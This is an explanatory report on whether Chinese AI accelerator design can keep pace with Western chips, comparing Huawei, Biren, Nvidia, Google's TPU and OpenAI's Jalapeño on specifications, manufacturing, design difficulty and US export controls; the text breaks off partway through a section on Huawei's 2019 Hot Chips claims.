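# Can Chinese AI chip design keep pace with leading Western accelerators?

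## What an AI accelerator consists of and how two of them are compared

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are accelerators. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any accelerator as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Washington has changed the limits more than once since then, but how well Chinese firms can supply themselves has remained a question of trade policy.

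One argument says they can supply themselves well enough to keep up. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI accelerators are comparatively easy to design.
2. Chinese designers can use the same foundries as Western designers. (A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs.)
3. So Chinese accelerators can keep pace with Western ones.

The first premise initially seems plausible, because an accelerator repeats a few circuits many times. Nvidia states that its Blackwell Ultra contains 160 copies of one processor block. The second premise needs a date, because the rules on foundry access have changed repeatedly, and a rule of 19 November 2026 sharply narrowed that access. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because design and foundry work are only two steps in a longer process, and a weakness in any step can hold back the finished product.

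### How a chip comes about

Most accelerator designers are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. The largest in China is Huawei, whose chip arm HiSilicon designs the Ascend series. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Huawei will have 62% of the domestic accelerator market in 2026, followed by Cambricon, which designs the Siyuan chips, with 14%. Alibaba designs its Zhenwu chips through a subsidiary, T-Head, mainly for its own cloud. Moore Threads, which Nvidia's former China head founded in 2020, and Biren both design GPUs, which are more flexible than the specialised chips of the other three. Among Western designers, Nvidia dominates, AMD is its main rival in GPUs, and Google designs TPUs for its own data centres.

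The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, which prints it on silicon wafers. TSMC of Taiwan makes Nvidia's accelerators. Samsung of South Korea also runs an advanced foundry, and China's leading foundry is SMIC. A memory maker produces the fast memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron supply Nvidia, while CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to produce this kind of memory in volume.

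A packaging company then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and China has large packaging firms such as JCET. A system builder then wires dozens or thousands of packaged chips together. Nvidia and Huawei both do this themselves. Finally, software turns a programmer's model into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, and Huawei's use CANN.

A "Chinese chip" may still depend on foreign companies for some of these steps. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, but a teardown cited by the research institute Epoch AI found that TSMC had made the logic dies and Samsung or SK Hynix had made the memory.

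### Inside the package

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one packaged accelerator holds several. The logic dies do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of ordinary memory dies stacked together, sits beside them. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring but does no computing. Because the wires are short and number in the thousands, data moves between memory and logic much faster than it could across a circuit board. The package also has links to other chips. Huawei quotes 2 TB/s (terabytes per second) for these links on its current Ascend 950, and Nvidia quotes 1.8 TB/s on Blackwell. Both figures appear to count traffic in both directions.

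How many arithmetic circuits fit in the package depends first on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names like "7 nm" and "3 nm", but these no longer match any real length on the chip, so transistor density is the safer comparison. Epoch AI puts SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip, reaches about 224 million.

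A lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on one small field of the wafer at a time, which limits a logic die to roughly 850 mm². Designers who want more silicon put several dies side by side. Blackwell Ultra joins two dies of about the maximum size with a 10 TB/s connection, so that software treats them as one chip. Huawei's 910C similarly packs two earlier 910B chips together, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

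Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a larger die is more likely to contain one, so yield falls steeply as dies grow. This is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in its newer chip. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI's explanation is that the 950 relies much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature, and smaller dies waste fewer wafers.

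### Peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth

The headline number for an accelerator is its peak arithmetic speed, measured in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. This number means little unless the numerical precision is also given, because a chip can process more numbers per second when each is stored in fewer bits, and so less precisely. The FP16, FP8 and FP4 formats use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, and BF16 is a variant of FP16.

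Even at one precision, the figure varies with the source and the counting method. Nvidia's technical description of Blackwell Ultra gives 15 PFLOPS at FP4. For a server with eight of the same GPUs, Nvidia lists both 144 and 108 PFLOPS, or 18 and 13.5 per chip. The higher figure is for calculations that skip some of the zeros in the data. The lower is the "dense" rate, which includes them, and it matches the entry in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. The figures for Rubin also differ. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports Nvidia's launch figure of 50 PFLOPS, whereas the ratios in Epoch AI's analysis imply about 35.

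Memory bandwidth, the other basic specification, is the rate at which data moves between memory and logic. When it is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle.

Huawei's figures for the Ascend 950 come from Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) described two versions with the same logic die but different memory. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* gives 300 PFLOPS of dense BF16 across 384 of the 910C chips, or 0.78 PFLOPS each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C's memory figures.

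| Chip | Year | Process | Peak arithmetic (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 7 nm class, many dies from TSMC | 0.78 at BF16; no FP8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 1 at FP8; 2 at FP4 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | SMIC N+3 | 1 at FP8; 2 at FP4 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC 4N | 0.99 at FP16; 1.98 at FP8 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
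| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | TSMC 4NP | 4.5 at FP8; 13.5 at FP4 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | TSMC N3P | about 35 at FP4 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

The 950DT, the strongest Chinese chip in the table, is very new. The first cluster to use it started running in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei has sold computing time on Ascend 950 clusters in China since 30 September and abroad since 30 November.

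The 950DT has about half the FP8 throughput of the H100, a chip from 2022 (1 PFLOPS against 1.98), and slightly more memory bandwidth. Its specified memory of 144 GB is nearly twice the H100's, though Epoch AI assumes that the units shipping in 2026 carry 96 GB.

### Measures that combine or adjust the specifications

US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is meant to put different precisions on one scale. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, using the highest result at any precision. The H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), the 910C about 12,500 (781 × 16) and the Ascend 950 8,000 (1,000 × 8).

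Huawei's newer chip, the 950, therefore has a TPP more than a third lower than that of the older 910C. McGuire reads the drop as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, which fits with Epoch AI's point about smaller dies. But TPP doesn't reflect one improvement. The 910C cannot run FP8 natively, so it has to run FP8 models at 16 bits, at a peak of 0.78 PFLOPS. The 950 runs them at 1 PFLOPS, about a quarter faster.

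H100-equivalents express computing power as a number of H100 chips, so that totals can include different chip models. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 rate by the H100's, except for the 910C, where it compares FP16 rates. A 910C then counts as 0.79 of an H100, a 950 as 0.51 and a B300 as 2.3. The measure excludes memory, networking and software. It also excludes FP4, where Nvidia's recent chips have gained most.

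Performance per watt matters when electricity is scarce, and it too depends on precision. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists the B300 at 1,400 watts and its predecessor, the B200, at 1,200. The B300 is more efficient at FP4, where it is 50% faster, but less efficient at FP8, where the two chips are equally fast.

Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's B300 per dollar than per chip. Nobody has published an authoritative price for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips tie on bandwidth per dollar.

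How well a chip compares depends as much on the rival chosen as on the measure, which leaves a lot of room to pick a flattering number. The B300 has 6.75 times the processing power of the 950DT at FP4, 4.5 times at FP8 and twice the memory bandwidth, but it may not lead on bandwidth per dollar. According to Morgan Stanley data reported by The Next Web, the Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 produce 50 to 150% more output per second than Nvidia's H20. But the H20 is a version of the H200 that Nvidia deliberately weakened for the Chinese market, and by McGuire's comparison the H200 has more than six times its processing power.

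Specifications also give only a chip's maximum performance, and chips in use fall short of it by different amounts. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the nearly 80% expected from their specifications. The difference comes from software, reliability and everything else that leaves arithmetic units idle. DeepSeek's figure is a single result for an older chip, and there is no comparable public test of the 950DT.

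### Training, prefill and decode

The most important specification depends on the job. Training creates a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers it consists of, using huge amounts of data. Running a finished model has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, and in decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Prefill speed depends mostly on arithmetic throughput, because the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory on thousands of prompt tokens. During decode, the chip has to read the weights again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them each time, so speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

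A rough calculation shows how far apart the two are. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. Every token needs about two operations per weight, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.4 quadrillion operations. At peak speed that takes an Ascend 950 about 1.4 seconds and an H100 about 0.7. For decode, the chip must move 70 GB per token. The 950DT can do that 57 times a second, the H100 48 times and the 950PR 23 times. So the 950DT loses to the H100 by half in one stage and beats it slightly in the other. (Real services answer many users at once and share each reading of the weights among them, which makes arithmetic count for more in decode than it does here.)

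Huawei has split its product line accordingly. It sells the 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei also split the line because it struggles to get true HBM, which the 950PR doesn't seem to use.

Training is the hardest case for a chip like the 950DT because it needs both high arithmetic throughput and high memory bandwidth, so good bandwidth does not make up for having half a rival's throughput. Training also needs fast links between chips, since thousands of them must keep exchanging results for weeks or months.

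### Three meanings of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" might mean that Chinese chips stay a fixed number of years behind. Epoch AI expects them to lag by three to four years in performance until at least 2030. In FP8 arithmetic the lag is now strictly more than four years, because Huawei's 950DT of late 2026 does not match Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The 950DT's successor, the Ascend 960DT, should roughly match the H100. Huawei has moved that chip forward to the first quarter of 2027, and the figures in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) imply just under 2 PFLOPS of FP8 per chip. The lag in memory bandwidth is shorter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists 9.6 TB/s for the 960DT, more than the 8 TB/s Nvidia reached with Blackwell in late 2024. If the chip arrives on time and as described, Huawei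 will be a little over two years behind on that measure.

Keeping pace might instead mean holding the performance ratio constant, which is a stricter test. If the leader's chips improve by a factor *g* each year and the follower stays *L* years behind, the leader's advantage is *g* to the power *L*. With a four-year lag and improvement of 1.6 times a year, the leader is about 6.6 times ahead. If the leader speeds up to doubling every year, the same lag means a gap of 16 times. Epoch AI similarly forecasts that Nvidia's performance lead at FP4 will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 within a year while the lag stays at three to four years. McGuire, who uses TPP and starts from the 910C, forecasts that it will grow from 5 times to 17 by late 2027. Claims that China is "holding steady at four years" and that it is "falling further behind" can therefore both be right about the same chips.

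The third meaning is equal total output, or performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips. A country with weaker chips could in principle make more of them, but it would need seven times as many to make up for a sevenfold deficit per chip, and Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's.

If design were easy and the foundries were shared, as the argument assumes, Chinese and Western chips should perform similarly, so the ratio would be near one. Total output might still differ, because Chinese firms would have to win their share of the foundries' capacity and of the world's HBM. A steady lag in years requires neither premise. Epoch AI forecasts one for chips that SMIC makes on a process with half the density of TSMC's.

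## How hard it is to design an AI accelerator

The matrix unit, which does most of an AI model's arithmetic, is easier to design than the parts around it. Its layout is simple and repetitive, and newcomers have built good ones quickly. The argument that accelerators are easy to design rests mainly on this unit, but the surrounding parts determine how much of its capacity a chip can use.

### The matrix unit

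Multiplying matrices means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. The circuit that does this for one pair at a time is called a multiply-accumulate cell, and a matrix unit is a grid of these cells.

Google's TPUs arrange the grid as a systolic array. Each cell holds one of the model's weights. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one cell to the right each clock cycle, while running totals move down. Suppose a column has three cells with weights 2, 5 and 1, and the inputs are 3, 4 and 6. The top cell computes 3 × 2 and passes down 6. The next adds 4 × 5 and passes down 26. The last adds 6 × 1, and the sum of 32 leaves the grid. The column to its right does the same with its own weights, one cycle later.

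The cells are identical, so engineers can design one and copy it thousands of times. They also need almost no control circuitry, because the data moves on a fixed schedule. The arrangement saves power too, since reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic, and each input the unit reads serves a whole row of cells.

The peak speed of such a grid follows from a short formula, in which the 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations:

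peak speed = 2 × number of cells × clock rate

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, which had a grid of 256 × 256 (65,536) cells running at 700 MHz. Each cell could do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the chip's peak was about 92 trillion operations per second. The K80, the Nvidia GPU Google was using at the time, peaked at 2.8 trillion per die, though at a higher precision.

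### How quickly newcomers have built chips

Google started the TPU project after projecting in 2013 that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The chip was working in those data centres 15 months after the project started. Those 15 months included inventing the architecture and the compiler (the software that translates models into the chip's instructions), according to the team's conference slides, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017).

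The engineers met the schedule by keeping the job small. The first TPU could run trained models but not train them. It worked on 8-bit integers and had about a dozen instructions, which an ordinary server sent to it. It had none of the circuits that general-purpose processors use to predict what a program will do next. Control circuits, which Jouppi and colleagues call much harder to design in a CPU or GPU, took up 2% of the die. Even so, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the K80 and the Intel processor whose load it was meant to reduce.

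Google's later chips did more, but the team stayed frugal. The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google’s TPU Design Team* describes a team with limited staff and money that deliberately separated the goals where the chip had to excel from those where it only had to work. For TPU v3, the team kept the 16 nm process of TPU v2, doubled the matrix units and raised the clock from 700 to 940 MHz, which works out to about 2.7 times the peak speed.

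A company starting today can license finished blocks, such as memory controllers and link circuits, instead of designing the whole chip itself. It can also hire a design-service firm to turn its logic into a layout that a foundry can make. Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek are all partners in Meta's in-house chips, according to chip industry sources cited in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026). China has design-service firms too, such as VeriSilicon.

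The best recent evidence that designing an AI accelerator is easy is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, developed with Broadcom. It is meant for running models, not training them. It has one compute die of about 840 mm², close to the maximum size, made on the same TSMC process as Nvidia's Rubin. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) lists a peak of 13.4 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision for the revised die, compared with 17.5 for one of Rubin's two compute dies. OpenAI's first chip therefore reached 77% of Rubin's peak per die, at lower power (700 watts against 900 to 1,150).

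OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but the numbers are OpenAI's, and the tests used short, single exchanges that are easier to tune for than real agent workloads. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Against early Rubin results, Jalapeño was still ahead per megawatt and about level per dollar.

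OpenAI puts the project at nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a designer sends the finished layout to the foundry. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024, and Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had already been working together for more than 18 months. For a firm that starts without a team, 16 to 18 months is the more useful estimate. It is close to the 1.5 to 2 years that Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026) gives as the usual time for designing a specialised chip from scratch.

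OpenAI attributes part of the speed to its own AI models, which it used to explore possible circuits and shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and checking. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance shrank the matrix engine by 10% and the vector units, which handle the rest of the arithmetic, by 8%. A small step in process technology might shrink those blocks by about as much. It is harder to estimate how many months AI saved, because Broadcom also reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next.

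Jalapeño may be an exception, though. Shan and colleagues say that first-generation chips generally aren't competitive, and that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes have not succeeded despite much more time. Liu's sources are more optimistic about Meta and expect its purchases of in-house chips to catch up with Google's or Amazon's soon. TechNews' *科技巨擘紛紛自研晶片！微軟、Google、Meta 全入局，圍攻輝達 AI 霸權* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that Nvidia will keep 70 to 75% of the AI chip market until 2030, even as its largest customers spend billions on replacing it. Software and manufacturing capacity explain some of that share, but the chips themselves are probably hard to match.

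### Why peak speed is the easiest figure to match

A chip reaches its peak speed only if memory supplies data fast enough to keep every cell busy. The first TPU's memory delivered only 34 GB/s, while its cells could perform about 46 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second, so they had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times to stay busy. One of Google's applications, a type of network then common for speech and translation, used each byte only 64 times. This limited it to about 4.4 trillion operations per second, and in practice it ran at 3.7 trillion.

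Across the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues measured, the TPU averaged 21.4 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of its peak. On one of them it was only 1.2 times as fast as an Intel processor, although its peak speed was more than 30 times as high.

The team then modelled how the chip would have performed with different specifications:

| Change to the first TPU | Effect on peak speed | Effect on average speed achieved |
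|---|---|---|
| Four times the memory bandwidth | none | about 3 times as fast |
| Four times the clock rate | 4 times as high | little change |
| Four times as many cells (512 × 512) | 4 times as high | slightly slower |

The last row comes out this way because a bigger grid leaves more of its cells unused when a matrix doesn't fit it. A grid 256 cells wide covers a 600 × 600 matrix in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. A grid 512 cells wide needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds.

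This is why peak arithmetic is the easiest figure to match. A designer with spare silicon can raise it by adding more arithmetic cells, whether or not the chip gets any faster at real work. It is also why Google's 15-month schedule is weaker evidence than it seems that accelerators are easy to design. In that time, Google built the easy part, the arithmetic, but left out the part that mattered most, an interface to the faster memory that the K80 used. With more time, the team could have added that interface, and the TPU would have achieved about three times the speed.

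### The hard parts

Feeding the cells has become harder since then, because the components of a chip improve at different rates. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, summarises a Google paper that compares the energy cost of operations at 45 nm and at 7 nm. The average operation became 2.6 times as efficient. Access to on-chip memory improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, and sending a signal along a given length of wire by less than 2. Arithmetic is by comparison almost free, and a modern design is largely a plan for moving data as little as possible. Jalapeño, for example, divides its cores and its HBM into slices, so that each group of cores reads mainly from the memory nearest to it. (Obtaining the HBM is a separate problem, and for Chinese firms a worse one.)

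Links between chips need a different kind of engineering. The circuits at each end send on the order of a hundred billion bits per second down a single pair of wires and must recover them from a badly distorted signal. These circuits are partly analogue, so they shrink less than logic when the manufacturing process improves, and engineers must tune them for each process. The first TPU avoided this by plugging into an ordinary server slot. Later versions have a dedicated network, which could join 3,072 chips by the fourth generation, according to *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025). OpenAI relied on Broadcom for networking technology, and the links are probably the part a newcomer would least want to design alone.

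Low-precision number formats are the most efficient way to fit in more cells. An 8-bit whole-number multiplier can take a sixth of the area and energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, which is too coarse for a model's weights unless the hardware also stores a shared scaling factor for each small block of numbers. Keeping the model accurate is harder than designing the multiplier because it takes extra circuits, along with software and training methods that work with them.

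The designer also has to guess which number formats models will use by the time the chip ships. Google found that some applications needed floating-point arithmetic after all. Huawei's 910C, which lacks FP8, gets no extra speed from models in that format.

Power limits both the number of cells and their clock rate. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and power rises with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage, so the last bit of speed adds a lot of heat. Google's first three TPUs went from 75 watts to 280 and then 450, and Google switched to liquid cooling for the third. Designing a chip to save power when it is not busy also takes time. The first TPU used 88% of its full power at a tenth of its full load, because the schedule left no time for many energy-saving features.

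Verification means finding design mistakes before tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacturing, because a finished chip can't be edited. Repeated cells make this easier, since a correct cell stays correct when copied. Memory controllers and the on-chip network are harder to verify because their faults may appear only when several rare events coincide, and engineers can simulate only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

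A missed fault delays a chip by months. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025 and by late August 2026 had spent only three months testing real chips, so about half a year passed between tape-out and a working sample. By then a second version was in the foundry, with about 25% better performance per watt. OpenAI made that version to improve the chip rather than to fix a fault, but a firm correcting a serious bug would face the same wait.

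Flexibility is a problem because models keep changing during the year or two it takes to design a chip and the years it then stays in service. In July 2016, two types of neural network made up 90% of the work on Google's TPUs. The next year, Google researchers introduced a different type, the transformer, which now underlies nearly all large language models. The first TPU's designers left some room for change, but later TPUs needed new hardware, including special cores for looking up entries in the huge tables that recommendation systems use.

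GPUs handle such shifts better than the specialised chips of Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba, but are less efficient. An analyst quoted by The Next Web thinks the two types are becoming less distinct as models grow more complex. A Chinese designer therefore can't avoid this problem by building a more specialised chip, unless its customers are content to run a narrow range of models.

Nvidia also releases a new or improved data-centre chip about once a year. If a design takes 1.5 to 2 years, a rival needs at least two teams working in parallel to match that pace, and it must start each chip before it has learned much from the last one. OpenAI has yet to put its first chip into service, but its second generation is deep in development and a third is taking shape. Huawei plans a similar pace, with the Ascend 950 in 2026, the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, so it evidently has the staff for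 a yearly cycle. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations.

A chip that reaches tape-out quickly can still take a long time to ship. Rubin taped out in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño. Rubin systems were reaching customers in August 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of Jalapeño's early output at the end of 2027. Orders for foundry capacity and memory explain some of the difference, and so does Nvidia's experience in turning designs into products.

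### Design software

An AI accelerator can have tens of billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers instead write a description of what a circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns it into logic gates, arranges and wires them, and checks that every signal arrives on time. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but develops much of its software in the United States. The software must also follow the rules of the particular manufacturing process, which the foundry supplies as a design kit, so a toolset that works well for TSMC's process won't necessarily be ready for SMIC's.

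In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told all three companies that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce.

The rule of 19 November 2026 did not restore the restriction on chip design software. The official summary, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), includes no new restriction on such software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as covering the design of advanced chips, but the provisions in question concern how foundries and packaging firms must treat orders from certain chip designers.

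Two older restrictions have outlasted the 2025 control. One, in force since August 2022, requires a US licence to send China software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC uses from its 2 nm generation onwards. This has little effect on designers who use SMIC, because its processes rely on an older type of transistor.

The other control is the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. The United States added Huawei in 2019, Cambricon in 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in 2023. The truce of July 2025 did not restore normal access for these companies.

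Chinese companies make substitutes for many of the individual tools, but none is known to match the complete American toolset for large digital chips on advanced processes. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese EDA company, is strongest in analogue circuits and display panels. Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had built tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. The Ascend 950 uses a much finer process, and Huawei has not made clear which tools it used to design the chip.

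Huawei has been on the Entity List for seven years but still releases new accelerators. Losing American design software seems to make chip design slower and more expensive without stopping it. Designers that depend on American tools face a greater risk, because the US government showed in 2025 that it can cut off new licences and updates within days.

### Money and people

A first production run needs a set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern into the lithography machine. For the newest processes, a set costs tens of millions of dollars, and fixing a mistake can mean replacing many of the masks. Salaries, software licences and purchased circuit designs can bring the cost of an advanced chip to several hundred million dollars before the first sale. Huawei, which expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026 according to The Next Web, can afford a failed chip much more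 easily than a company the size of Biren.

A company can buy photomasks more easily than it can acquire design experience. The 2017 TPU paper has 76 authors, and one of them, Richard Ho, now leads OpenAI's hardware programme. OpenAI's first chip therefore came from people who had designed chips before. China gains experience in the same way. The founder of Moore Threads, for example, came from Nvidia. Huawei's engineers have also had several generations of Ascend chips to learn from, so a simple shortage of talent is an unconvincing explanation for its lag.

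### The part of the premise that holds

Designing a matrix unit is easy by the standards of advanced chips. Designing a competitive chip for running models is also within reach of a rich company that hires experienced people and buys the difficult blocks from suppliers. There is much less evidence that such a company can design a chip that also trains models well and connects to thousands of others, then have a better one ready a year later. Google has done this after more than ten years of work, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it can.

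Even the easy part depends on manufacturing. Die area and transistor density limit the number of cells in the formula, and Jalapeño reaches its peak of 13.4 PFLOPS on a TSMC process about twice as dense as SMIC's best. At SMIC's density, the same area would hold about half as many cells and give about 6.7 PFLOPS at the same clock rate. Huawei's Ascend 950 has nearly the same total area of logic, but its peak is only 2 PFLOPS. The comparison is rough, because a less advanced process also limits clock speed and power, and the two chips divide their silicon differently. But even after adjusting for density, the gap is more than a factor of three, and some of it may well come from design.

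## Chinese and Western designs compared on similar manufacturing

Comparing Huawei's Ascend 950 with an Nvidia chip measures SMIC's manufacturing as much as Huawei's design. Judging design alone requires Chinese and Western chips made by the same foundry on nearly the same process. A few such chips exist because Huawei could order freely from TSMC until 2020, and Biren could until late 2022. Neither company has that access today, so the best evidence about Chinese design skill is several years old.

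### Three accelerators on TSMC's 7 nm generation

*DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019) described Huawei's Ascend 910 at the Hot Chips conference in August 2019. Nvidia launched the A100 nine months later (AIwire, *Nvidia Launches Ampere GPU with Up to 20X the AI Performance*, 2020). *壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (Hong and Xu, 2022) presented Biren's BR100 at Hot Chips in August 2022. TSMC made all three chips.

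The speeds below are for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in teraflops (1,000 TFLOPS make one PFLOPS). The area covers all the logic silicon, including the 910's separate input/output die.

| | Huawei Ascend 910 | Nvidia A100 | Biren BR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented or launched | August 2019 | May 2020 | August 2022 |
| TSMC process | N7+ | N7 | 7 nm |
| Peak speed (TFLOPS) | 256 | 312 | 1,024 |
| Logic area (mm²) | 624 (456 + 168) | 826 | 1,074 (2 × 537) |
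| Power (watts) | 350 | 400 | 550 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| TFLOPS per mm² | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| TFLOPS per watt | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.86 |

(The A100 figures are for the 40 GB launch version; NVIDIA lists 2.0 TB/s for the 80 GB version. The BR100's memory bandwidth comes from Wccftech.)

On paper, the 910 and the A100 are about level. Huawei's chip delivers 9% more performance per square millimetre and 6% less per watt, and it came out first. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Huawei's N7+ process used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a newer way of printing fine patterns, for a few layers, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* points out. But TechInsights thinks TSMC made the 910's input-output die on an older 12 or 16 nm process, which lowers the chip's performance per square millimetre. Without that die, the 910 reaches 0.56 TFLOPS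 per mm². Nvidia also used some of the A100's area for 64-bit arithmetic, which is meant for scientific computing and is of little use in AI.

Biren's BR100 has far more arithmetic units than either of the other chips. It has 32 processor clusters, each with 16 matrix engines of 1,024 multiply-accumulate cells, for a total of 524,288 cells. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022) gives the clock rate as 1 GHz. At two operations per cell per cycle, the peak is 1,049 TFLOPS, close to Biren's figure. The A100's peak implies about 110,000 cells running at 1.41 GHz. The BR100's slower clock saves power, which helps explain how it could run almost five times as many cells on 550 watts.

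Biren did not raise the BR100's memory bandwidth in proportion to its peak compute. For every thousand operations at peak speed, the BR100's memory can supply 1.6 bytes, compared with 5.0 for the A100 and 4.7 for the 910. Biren added more than 300 MB of on-chip memory so that the chip could reuse data instead of fetching it again, but this helps only when that data fits on the chip.

Nvidia's newest chip in August 2022 was the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Biren's New GPUs Have 77 Billion Transistors* lists it at about 1,000 TFLOPS in BF16 and 700 watts. Biren, founded in 2019, designed a chip with about the same peak 16-bit performance, using less power and an older process, but with half the memory bandwidth.

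Neither Chinese chip copies Nvidia's layout. Each of the 910's 32 cores contains a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 cells, which multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices in one cycle, and Chips and Cheese found the BR100 structured very differently from Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. But Biren, which designed the BR100, did hire experienced people. Its chief technology officer, Mike Hong, had been chief GPU architect at HiSilicon, and another senior hire had run AMD's research centre in Shanghai, according to The Next Platform.

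### Paper speed and real speed

All of these numbers come from the companies that sell the chips, which choose how to calculate them. At Hot Chips, Huawei showed a slide on "computing density" that listed the 910's 256 TFLOPS with an area of 182.4 mm², which covers only the 32 cores (each 1.9 × 3 mm). That works out to 1.4 TFLOPS per mm², more than three times the figure for the whole chip. Huawei compared this with Nvidia's V100, which TSMC had made on an older 12 nm process, so the comparison is weak evidence about design.

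Huawei also revealed little about how the chip performed on real work. *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019) records that an audience member asked whether Huawei would take part in MLPerf, the industry's standard set of benchmarks, and was told to wait for an announcement.

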